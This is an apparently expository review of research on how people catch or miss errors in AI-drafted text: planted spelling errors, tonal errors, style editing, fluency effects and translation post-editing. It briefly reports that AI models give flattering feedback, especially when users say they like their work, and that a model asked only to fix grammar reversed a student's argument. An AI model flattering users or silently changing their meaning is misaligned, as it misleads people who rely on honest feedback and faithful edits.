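Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, recorded what people did with faulty AI text and then asked them about it. They invited 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job at an invented company in 15 minutes, with five more if they asked. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had set it to put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. They chose this kind of mistake because it is clear, easy to fix and rarely a matter of opinion.

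Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the system filters them. The researchers expected people who knew how the assistant worked to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters.

Instead, people who had also learned how the assistant works accepted significantly more faulty suggestions per word than people who had learned only how to use it (0.011 against 0.006, p = 0.015). In a 300-word letter, that is about three faulty suggestions against two. Faulty suggestions also made up a larger share of those they accepted (22.6% against 14.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Their final letters also contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly,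 with a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67).

There are good reasons to doubt that the longer explanation caused this. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed: 22% of accepted suggestions were faulty among those who had learned only how to use the assistant, compared with 11% among those who had also learned how it works. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). Native language could also affect Grammarly's error counts for the final letters, which include mistakes people typed themselves.

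All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors, and some accepted faulty ones anyway. They were selective, since choosing blindly would have made about 40% of the accepted suggestions faulty. Some said they avoided suggestions with errors, and others said they accepted them and then removed the mistake. Nobody described leaving a known mistake in the letter. So the experiment shows that people who know an assistant makes errors still let some through, but it doesn't show that they had noticed those particular errors.

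Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to over-trust it. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because neither group thought the assistant was reliable about spelling and grammar. Asked to rate whether the suggestions were error-free on a scale from 1 to 5, the group that saw the short video gave an average of 1.71 and the group that saw the longer one gave 2.13. The longer video may simply have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it failed a basic question about whether the assistant relied on AI, while everyone in the short-video group answered correctly. The researchers mention the video's length as a possible reason.

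### Disagreeing without acting

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured whether people disagreed with an AI's scores separately from whether they revised their own, though the participants were rating teaching videos rather than editing text. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points, producing 26 usable errors. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

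On average, the experts rated their agreement at 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct AI scores. The researchers report an AUC of 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen response to a planted error shows lower agreement than a randomly chosen response to a correct score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Experts who couldn't tell the two apart would get 50%. The experts clearly disagreed (a rating of 1 or 2) with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. Bigger errors were easier to spot. Experts disagreed with 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

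However, they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the 312 cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% of the 960 where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. Leaving a rating unchanged was usually the right response to a bad AI score, because each expert had given their own score before seeing the AI's. Of the revisions that followed a planted error, only 17% moved towards the false score and away from the reference score, which is about 11 of the 312 cases.

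An expert in the experiment who disagreed with the AI and did nothing kept their own judgement, but an employee who has doubts about "We guarantee" in a draft and doesn't change it sends the guarantee. The experiment is good evidence that people can disagree with an AI without acting on that disagreement, but it doesn't measure how often they knowingly send a faulty email.

### Why people might leave an error in

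People may send an error they have noticed because fixing it takes work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI-drafted replies in which errors and unnecessary details could leave physicians with more editing. A physician who expected to save time may settle for a reply that is good enough, and in the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer AI errors when correction took extra work. But many of the surviving errors were easy to fix. About 13 of Biro's 20 physicians left the mistyped medicine name, and 12 of 13 editors left "45 degrees", which needed one new number. In the cover-letter experiment, a clean suggestion was usually available next to the faulty one. Most of these people probably hadn't noticed the error.

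People may also doubt their own judgement. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports that journalists, including professionals, filmed videos from AI scripts without fixing obvious errors such as made-up phrases. The researchers suspect that the journalists treated the AI as the expert even though they were the experts themselves, but they may just as well have overlooked the errors.

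Biro and colleagues' explanations for their physicians' behavior, as listed by Medical Economics, have the same ambiguity. They include automation bias, fatigue, a tendency to assume that the AI's answer matches one's own, and difficulty seeing another diagnosis once the draft has supplied a plausible one. Any of these could stop a physician from noticing the error. Doubt is a better explanation when the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge, but a poor one for the cover letters, whose writers rated their confidence in writing English at 4.5 out of 5.

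People who share a task can each assume that someone else has done the checking, but there is little direct evidence that this diffusion of responsibility affects how people review drafts. Participants in the cover-letter experiment agreed less strongly that they were accountable for all aspects of the letter (3.63 and 3.67 out of 5 in the two groups) than that they were its main contributor (4.29 and 4.08). The researchers didn't test whether people who felt less accountable left more errors. The physicians who signed dictated notes with the transcriptionists' question marks still in them may have assumed that someone else had dealt with the gaps, but haste is an equally good explanation.

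Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and reasonably decide it is too small to matter. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that people who accepted faulty suggestions may have been sensibly saving effort, and the raters who judged the letters' relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference between the two groups. The omissions in the AI discharge notes may be similar, since physicians writing without AI often left out the same items. This explanation doesn't work for a possible blood clot or a child with ketoacidosis, because a physician who had recognised either would hardly have thought it minor. It is therefore likely that most errors people knowingly send are trivial, and that most dangerous errors get through because nobody recognises them.

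Researchers could test this by asking people, right after they send a message, whether they left in anything they knew was wrong. They would have to ask before showing the message again, since a second look could reveal errors the sender had missed.

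## Errors of tone and whether senders recognise them

Researchers can't count missed tonal errors the way they count missed errors in delivery dates. A sender can check a date against the message thread, but nothing in the thread shows how warm an apology should be. The sender can read a draft apology attentively, find nothing wrong with it and still offend the recipient.

### Four kinds of tonal error

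Suppose a consultant owes a report to Daniel Weber, a client of six years with whom she exchanges short, friendly emails. The report is late, and Weber told her on the phone that he had to postpone a presentation to his board because of it. Her team has noted that it hopes to finish by Friday. She asks an assistant to write to him and gets this:

> Dear Mr Weber, I hope this message finds you well. We regret any inconvenience caused by the delay. We will send you the finished report on Friday. We remain committed to delivering exceptional value.

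"Dear Mr Weber" is an error of formality. It would suit a new client, but the consultant and Weber have used first names for years, as the consultant can see from their earlier emails.

"We regret any inconvenience" is an error of warmth, because it is too cold for someone who has had to let down his board. This error is harder to check than the greeting, because Weber mentioned the board only on the phone. Drafts can also be too warm. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who was asking a supervisor for three more months of funding and toned down the draft's excessive gratitude for the supervisor's mentorship.

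"We will send" misstates the facts by overstating certainty, because the team only hopes to finish by Friday. If Weber rebooks his board meeting for Monday and the report isn't ready, the wording will have misled him as badly as a wrong date. A reviewer who thinks "we will" and "we hope to" mean the same thing won't check the notes.

"Delivering exceptional value" is an error of voice that only the consultant and people who know her writing can recognise. The phrase is neither rude nor false, but she would never write it. One user in *PersonaMail* always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting for the same reason.

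AI tools can change how certain a text sounds even when a person wrote it and wants only light corrections. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three AI models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student thought the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to correct only the grammar deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason.

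When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, which made the essays less personal. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. The study covered essays rather than emails, and newer models have since replaced the three small ones it tested. Still, someone who asks an assistant to tidy up "we hope to" may want to check that it hasn't become "we will".

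### Whose judgement counts

The consultant, Weber or a panel of outside judges could decide which words in the email are wrong, but each lacks some information. The consultant knows what she meant but not how Weber will take it. Weber knows how the email sounds to him, but he can't tell that "we will" overstates the team's plans until Friday passes without a report. Outside judges can rate many emails by the same standard, but they don't know about the six friendly years or the phone call.

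The detection rate for errors of tone depends on who decides what counts as an error. Suppose the consultant changes "Dear Mr Weber" and "exceptional value" and sends the rest as drafted. By her own standard, she has caught 100% of the errors. Weber would have minded the greeting, the stock opening line and the cold apology, so by his standard she caught one error of three, or 33%. Judges who dislike only the two clichés, "exceptional value" and "I hope this message finds you well", would put the rate at 50%. Anyone who had the thread would score a wrong date the same way.

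Errors of certainty are the easiest tonal errors to plant in an experiment, because researchers can supply notes that specify what the sender may promise. To establish errors of warmth or formality, they would need reactions from recipients, preferably ones who know the sender.

No published experiment appears to have planted tonal errors in AI-drafted emails and counted how many reviewers found them. The closest is *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), in which people wrote workplace messages with AI suggestions that the researchers had made either hesitant or self-assured. With hesitant suggestions, 73% of men and 80% of the other participants felt they had a lot or a great deal of control over the final message. With self-assured suggestions, the figures were 60% and 71%. Some people may have felt less in control because they noticed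 that the confident wording wasn't theirs, but control ratings don't show whether they noticed or removed it.

People notice some unsuitable wording. *Content-Driven Local Response* cites a study by Robertson and colleagues, who found that suggested email replies could be inappropriate for the relationship or the culture and that people edited a large fraction of them. Like other edits to real mail, these don't show how often people miss unsuitable wording.

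### Senders overestimate how well their tone carries

Research from before AI drafting gives some reason to doubt senders' judgement of their own tone. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments and found that people tend to believe they communicate better by email than they do. They explain this by proposing that writers "hear" their words in the tone they intend, while recipients have only the words. Two of the experiments supported this explanation by linking the overconfidence to difficulty setting aside one's own perspective.

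In *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, Riordan and Trichtinger (2016) describe three experiments on how well people convey and read emotion in emails. They varied how well the writer and reader knew each other and how much context was available. Both writers and readers were more confident than their accuracy justified. According to Medical Xpress' *Friends are no better than strangers in accurately identifying emotion* (2016), readers could tell that a writer was angry but not how angry. These experiments support Kruger's general conclusion, but they are not a direct replication, and none seems to exist.

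If friends are no better than strangers at reading emotion, the consultant can't count on Weber to read an apology as she meant it just because they have known each other for six years. Recipients may also see rudeness that the sender didn't intend. Yao and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of professionals have received emails that sounded disrespectful, partly because neutral messages can seem rude when the reader can't hear the sender's voice or see their face.

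Both sets of experiments predate AI drafts, and such drafts could make the problem smaller or larger. The consultant didn't choose the words "any inconvenience", so she may read them more as Weber will. But she knows she is sorry, so she may read regret into a phrase that conveys very little of it.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

Senders are presumably the best judges of whether a draft sounds like them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit AI drafts into their own style in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. Each of the 81 participants chose six writing tasks in which their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They listed some details to include for every task, then wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to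 reflect their own style.

To compare styles, the researchers used LUAR, a model that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it on texts by many authors so that texts by the same person get similar lists even when their subjects differ. The similarity of two texts with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by both lists' vector lengths. A value of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers chose LUAR because, of the models they tried, it was best at recognising which participant had written each unaided text.

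On average, editing moved the drafts a little over half a standard deviation closer to the participants' own unaided writing (Hedges' g = 0.55) and about 0.4 standard deviations further from AI text (g = −0.41). The drafts also moved closer to the editor's own style than to other participants' styles, so people were doing more than making the text sound human.

But the edited texts were still much more similar to AI text than to the participants' unaided writing (g = 1.43). This figure and the 0.55 can't be used together to calculate how much of the distance editing covered, because they come from different comparisons. The 0.55 comes from comparing the same drafts before and after editing, and the 1.43 from comparing the finished texts' similarity to AI writing with their similarity to the person's own. The edited texts were also more like one another than the unaided texts were (g = 1.42),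 and they were closer to other people's edited texts than to their own editors' unaided writing (g = 1.14).

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01, p = 0.91), and as more like them than the AI drafts they had started from (g = 0.56). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit AI drafts, 20 to write alone and three to use unedited AI text.

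Many of the participants' edits were small and personal. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced a phrase about a spirit of boundless generosity with "an amazing man". Some removed dashes and words that people associate with AI. But others added clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", so flowery language doesn't always mean that a person left the AI's wording unchanged. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, although the researchers had asked them to work on style.

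### Why a trace of AI style need not be an error

The style measure, LUAR, could have missed some of what makes a text sound like its author. The researchers had only two unaided texts to represent each person's style, both written for different tasks from the ones they edited. Someone's letter of apology may differ in style from their wedding vows even if they write both alone, and such differences would make an edited text look less like their own writing than it was. LUAR's similarity scores also correlated only weakly with participants' own ratings (r = 0.24).

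A perfect match with the sender's own writing is not always desirable. Unconventional edits, including apparent typing errors, made the texts more similar to the participants' own writing. A sender could therefore improve the score by adding their usual typos, but few recipients would think this made the email better. An edited draft that keeps most of its original sentences will also stay close to AI text, whether or not those sentences suit the sender.

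A trace of AI style may be a phrase the sender likes, one more tactful than they would have written, or one that would puzzle people who know them. Baumler and colleagues can't tell which, and they acknowledge that participants may have missed the traces or not considered them important to their style. The 1.43 therefore shows that people leave a lot of the AI's style in a draft, but it doesn't measure how often they miss tonal errors.

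People can sometimes tell that a text isn't in their voice. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an AI model. Compared with people who had no access, those who had the AI write much of their essay felt it was significantly less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with it. They had chosen to rely on AI, so they may have cared less about voice to begin with, and nobody they knew was going to read the essay. Baumler's participants cared about style and worked on it, which may be why they felt the result was theirs.

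### Finding words for the right tone

A sender may feel that a draft is wrong without being able to say why. In the three-step model of revision, this is a failure to diagnose the problem. Yao and colleagues watched eight regular email users write 24 sensitive messages, such as requests for a raise, using four AI writing tools. Some gave the AI a single label such as "polite", then found that it didn't convey what they meant. Others wrote long explanations but still left out something important. One called the recipient a "best friend" but didn't describe their history, and the draft missed the intended tone.

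Preset tones didn't solve this problem. Seven of the eight participants found the categories too rigid or not expressive enough, partly because an email can need more than one tone. One participant wanted to express frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the same message, and another wanted an informal opening but a formal justification.

The researchers then built PersonaMail, a system that asks about the relationship, the occasion and other influences on tone before it drafts an email. Sixteen people wrote an email with Google's Gemini and Gmail, then used PersonaMail. Their instructions to Gemini mentioned an average of 2.62 such influences, while with PersonaMail they considered 10.87. They rated PersonaMail's first draft 5.81 out of 7 and Gemini's 4.31.

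Much of the increase from 2.62 to 10.87 follows from the design, since choosing from a list is easier than thinking of everything unprompted. The comparison of quality is also weak, because everyone used Gemini first and had practised by the time they reached PersonaMail. Participants also rated their own emails, and no recipient confirmed that the tone was better. Still, the study suggests that people leave out much of what determines the right tone when they ask for a draft, so the assistant has to write without that information.

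People took longer to write the original email with PersonaMail than with Gemini. They spent about ten minutes describing what they wanted, compared with six for Gemini, but seven and a half minutes revising, compared with just over nine. Later emails that reused their saved preferences took about nine minutes in total, compared with 15 for the original email with Gemini. Practice probably explains part of that saving.

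### Asking an AI about the tone

A sender who is unsure about an email can ask an AI for feedback, but AI models tend to flatter. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether flattering feedback leads to worse emails. Its 198 participants each wrote two complaints, one to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than they had ordered and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then got feedback from an AI model at least twice, on matters including tone, and revised the emails themselves. Depending on the participant, the researchers told the model to judge on the merits, to be gently supportive or to be strongly flattering, or gave it no instructions about its manner.

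Another AI model, which had no information about the feedback each writer had received, graded the emails from 0 to 5. Emails improved by 0.34 points on average with objective feedback and 0.24 with the most flattering kind. The final grades did not differ significantly between the four groups after adjustment for first-draft quality (p = 0.96). People given objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those given gently supportive feedback, but the extra words made no detectable difference to the grade.

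This is moderately reassuring about flattery, since the confidence intervals make a difference of much more than 0.2 points unlikely. It is less reassuring about tone, because the grade covered the whole email and the grader was neither the shop nor the property manager. The participants also wrote the emails themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone asks an AI whether an AI draft sounds right.

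The model tended to flatter even without being told to. In a separate test on arguments, mathematical work and poems, Naveed and Fain compared its feedback with and without a statement that the user really liked the work. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive with the statement in 95% of comparisons, or 65% when the model was told to be objective. A sender would therefore do better to ask what might annoy the recipient than to say they like the draft and ask whether the tone is right.

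People may not enjoy more objective answers. In another experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions of the model. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47.

### How recipients react

Recipients can react badly to AI writing even when the wording is fine. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a friend, feedback from a colleague or one of two job applications. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but the researchers told participants different things about who had written them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, politeness and intelligence. The researchers standardised and averaged the ratings, so a score of zero is about average for the whole experiment.

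| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People thought far worse of Alex when they believed AI had written the email than when they believed Alex had (d = 1.69, where d, like g, is measured in standard deviations). Those given no information about who wrote it judged Alex about as favourably as those who thought Alex had written it alone (d = 0.07, not significant). They apparently didn't suspect AI, although 46% of participants had used it for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

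Even when the researchers raised the possibility of AI, people gave Alex much of the benefit of the doubt. If their impression was a weighted average of the two certain cases, the weight they gave to AI was

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20

so they behaved as if there were about a one in five chance that AI had written the email. The data are from November 2024, and people may have grown more suspicious since.

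Another study isolates sincerity, which the ten traits don't. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked 1,100 professionals about congratulatory messages written with different amounts of AI help. When a supervisor had used little AI, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had used a lot. The share who found the message professional also fell, from 95% to between 69% and 73%. The researchers told participants how much AI the supervisor had used, so this result isn't evidence for the claim in the university's summary that employees can often detect AI writing.

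The professionals were more lenient about their own use of AI, rating it similarly whether they had used a little or a lot. A manager who feels comfortable sending an AI-written note of congratulation may therefore misjudge how the team would feel if they knew AI had written it.

Readers seem to judge the use of AI most harshly in personal messages. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 people across six kinds of writing. Readers generally thought a writer less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after learning that the writer had used AI, and the drop was largest in social and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Zhu and Molnar also cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology written with AI less sincere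 and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only for translation or grammar.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 further experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not readers had already suspected it. This loss of trust is not itself a tonal error. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the wording was the same in every condition, so a reviewer could not have found the cause of the difference by reading the draft more carefully.

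An error of voice could still matter if it makes the recipient suspect AI. Alex was imaginary, so participants had no earlier emails to compare the message with. Weber has six years of the consultant's emails, and might wonder why she suddenly writes "I hope this message finds you well". Baumler and colleagues didn't test whether people who know a writer notice traces of AI style left in the text. If they do, even an unconfirmed suspicion could harm the sender, since participants who learned only that AI might have written Alex's email rated Alex about half a standard deviation lower than those who learned nothing.

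## How fluent, polished prose affects reading and error detection

AI drafts usually read well, whether or not their content is right. In the delivery email, "your order will arrive on 15 May" reads as smoothly with the wrong date as it would with the correct one. Fluency is how easily a text reads, and polish is how finished it looks, with correct spelling, tidy formatting and professional wording. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other, as in a polished contract that is hard to read.

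Fluency or polish could lead reviewers to miss errors in several ways. People may read easy text less closely. Easy text may also feel truer, so that a reviewer takes in every word and still accepts the wrong date. Or a finished look may suggest that someone has already done the checking. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Reading time | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| People read easy text less closely | Shorter for easy text | Worse for errors of every kind |
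| Easy text feels truer | Can stay the same | Worse for false statements, with less effect on omissions |
| A finished look signals that checking is over | Can go either way | Worse for errors of every kind, but better once people learn that the draft is unfinished |

In signal detection terms, reading less closely would lower a reviewer's sensitivity to errors. Text that feels true or looks finished would mainly raise the reviewer's threshold for flagging something.

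### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. An employee makes a similar mistake when they remember agreeing on 14 May but don't notice that a draft says "15 May".

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the best-supported explanation. Readers first check roughly whether the words fit what they know, and they look closely only if something seems wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they can miss the error because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God in a story involving water. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead, but warning people that a question may be faulty doesn't eliminate it. By the same logic,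 "15 May" should be easier to overlook than "15 November".

Song and Schwarz tested whether the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name in a question, depends on how easy the question is to read. They asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. The students had been told that some questions might have no correct answer and that they should answer "can't say" to those. Some read the questions in black Arial, the others in a grey font that imitates brush writing. With the clear font, 88% (15 of 17) answered "two", compared with 53% (8 of 15) with the difficult one. In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua, with his name substituted for Jonah's. With the clear font, 47% named a whale or a fish, compared with 23% with the difficult one.

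The difficult font also made students worse at a question with nothing wrong in it. When asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% named Switzerland with the clear font but only 53% with the difficult one. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (63% against 50%) and not statistically significant. Song and Schwarz argue that closer attention alone would not make people worse at an easy question. They think hard-to-read text feels less familiar, so people trust their first answer less, whether it is right or wrong. If so, people reviewing a hard-to-read draft would catch more errors but also doubt more correct details.

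Song and Schwarz also cite experiments on whether easy text feels truer. People more often believed statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. They were also more likely to accept a saying that rhymed, such as "woes unite foes", than one that meant the same but didn't rhyme.

Familiarity also makes text easier to read, which may be one reason people overlook typing errors in their own writing. They know what they meant to say and may read that instead of what is on the page. In other experiments that Song and Schwarz cite, people processed familiar persuasive messages less thoroughly than unfamiliar ones. An AI draft is new to its reviewer, so this should matter less on a first reading. But ease can create a false sense of familiarity. In one experiment, people were more likely to think they had already seen a new word if it was visually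 clear. Reviewers can also become familiar with a draft through repeated revisions, since someone who has asked an assistant for five versions of an email may have read some of the same sentences in each one.

### Failed replications

Later experiments mostly failed to show that hard-to-read fonts make people think more carefully. In *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston the Moses question. With a normal font 69% answered "two", and with a hard-to-read font 66% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

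In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues examined whether a difficult font helps people solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. An earlier experiment with 40 Princeton students had found that a difficult font raised the average score from 1.90 to 2.45 out of 3. Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across all 7,367 participants, the average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a difficult one. A replication of a similar experiment on logic puzzles also failed. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations in the original experiment and −0.03 in the replication.

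People took slightly longer over the puzzles when the font was hard to read, averaging 53 seconds compared with 50 in the four experiments that measured time. They got no more answers right, so the time someone spends on a text is an imperfect measure of how well they check it.

One small online replication, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), did reproduce the effect on the Moses question. In its analysis of 51 people's answers, 92% of those with the clear font said "two", compared with 69% of those with the difficult font. Allen and colleagues had warned participants about faulty questions, as Song and Schwarz had, but Meyer and colleagues had not, so a difficult font may help only people who are already looking for errors. The evidence for any effect is still fragile, because in both Allen's replication and Song and Schwarz's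 first experiment, one more answer of "two" in the difficult-font group would have made the difference non-significant by the usual test for comparing two proportions.

Fonts are also a poor stand-in for prose, since people usually see AI drafts and human drafts in the same font. The failed replications suggest that an ugly font is unlikely to help reviewers, but they leave open whether smooth wording hides errors.

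### Errors in fluent translations

Research on machine translation comes closer to answering that question, because the wording itself became more fluent. In 2016 Google launched a neural translation system whose output sounds much more natural than that of its older, statistical system. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) had 28 Japanese students correct a neural translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs. He compared their work with that of 43 similar students who had corrected the older system's translation of the same text.

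| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine translation | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the more fluent translation, but their finished versions of it contained fewer than half as many errors as their finished versions of the less fluent one. The number of errors left matters more to someone who receives the text.

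Yamada suggests that neural translation systems make errors like those of human translators, which students find harder to spot. In one example, the original text said Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" the computer company NeXT. The neural translation said he moved there, as if he had changed jobs. The translated sentence sounded natural in Japanese and accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left. They edited it less than the average sentence, so most probably didn't notice the problem.

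However, the same sentence was also one of the two worst in the older experiment. The neural system may have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. Suppose the ten remaining errors were equally hard to spot in both versions, and students corrected 68% of them in each. If they also corrected 82% of the other 21 errors in the older translation, the totals would match Yamada's results even if fluency hid no errors. The two experiments also tested different students in different years, and Yamada concludes that the groups' correction rates did not differ significantly.

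Other evidence suggests that editors mainly fix what sounds wrong. Yamada cites a study of English-to-Italian translation in which editors corrected 85% of the machine's errors, but a relatively high number of those they left involved accuracy. In the French study by Minder and colleagues, both groups of editors, translators and language-technology researchers, corrected most of the wrong technical terms. The language-technology researchers produced more accurate terms and wording, but seem to have left more errors in conveying the source text's meaning.

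Professional translators who could see the original text did better at catching errors of meaning. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019), 30 translators at the European Commission reviewed single sentences from neural machine translations, each next to its English original. About half of the sentences contained one error. The translators corrected 74% of the mistranslations and wrong terms, 44% of the wrong function words (small grammatical words), and 18% of the errors of register (words that didn't suit the style of the text).

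They also changed 16% of the correct words, so they altered unsuitable words hardly more often than suitable ones. The register errors came from changes that Commission staff had made to real translations, and some of those changes may have been a matter of taste. Still, the result adds to doubts about how well people catch errors of tone. It also shows that fluent text doesn't always hide errors of meaning, at least from experts who can compare one short sentence with its source. Checking a delivery date against a long thread is harder for an employee.

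Without the source, readers can judge a text by little except how it sounds and whether its content is plausible. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, asked 26 American intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian to pick out relevant Persian comments from English translations. Those who saw translations from two different neural systems judged relevance significantly more accurately than those who saw only one.

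The researchers had expected this because a difference between two fluent translations draws attention to a possible error. Someone could similarly check an email by asking two AI assistants for drafts and comparing the dates. But if both drafts leave out the right to cancel, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Atlassian's experiment with a polished proposal

Atlassian, which sells workplace collaboration software, tested the effect of polish directly. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed the answers of 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each participant reviewed a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk by building a self-help website. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of by the fall in requests.

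Atlassian randomly gave each reviewer one of three versions:

- a rough version without AI polish
- a version that AI had polished
- the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback

Atlassian defines polish as correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. Reviewers who got the polished version without a label were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough version to flag the missing plan, and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. Yet they spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly.

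These times are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply read polished text less. One possible explanation is that the polished version was longer. Atlassian gives no word counts, but its figures allow an estimate if reviewers read the whole text once. Length is reading time multiplied by speed, so the polished version would be

1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12 times as long

If "31% slower" means 31% more time per word, the result is 1.62 / 1.31 ≈ 1.24. An extra 12% to 24% of text would explain some, but not most, of the additional time.

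Reviewers may have spent the extra time working out what the business language meant rather than checking the proposal. Their slower reading suggests that the polished version was less fluent than the rough one. If so, ease of reading can't explain why they flagged fewer flaws, either by making them careless or by making the proposal feel truer.

The finished look is a better explanation for why reviewers criticised the polished version less. Without a label, 37% of reviewers rated the polished version as highly finalised, 2.5 times the share for the rough version, which implies about 15% for the latter. With the label, the share fell to 21%. Reviewers were then as willing to criticise the polished version as the rough one, and Atlassian reports that the label "almost entirely" removed the effect of polish. The label didn't reduce the author's credit for the work either. With it, 69% of reviewers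 thought the author had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% without it.

Even so, the experiment can't show how much the label itself contributed, because it came with a request for feedback, and people who are asked for criticism may offer more of it whatever the draft looks like. The label may have cancelled the effect of polish, or the request may have made up for it. To tell which, Atlassian would have needed another group that got the rough version with the same request.

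Reviewers may also have noticed flaws without mentioning them. Atlassian used a language model to sort their written answers, so anyone who saw a flaw but left it out would count as having missed it. The 18% drop in willingness to give feedback is about as large as the drops in flagging, so some of the effect could be reluctance to criticise a colleague whose work looks finished. That reluctance should matter less when people review an AI draft of their own email, because they aren't criticising a colleague's work.

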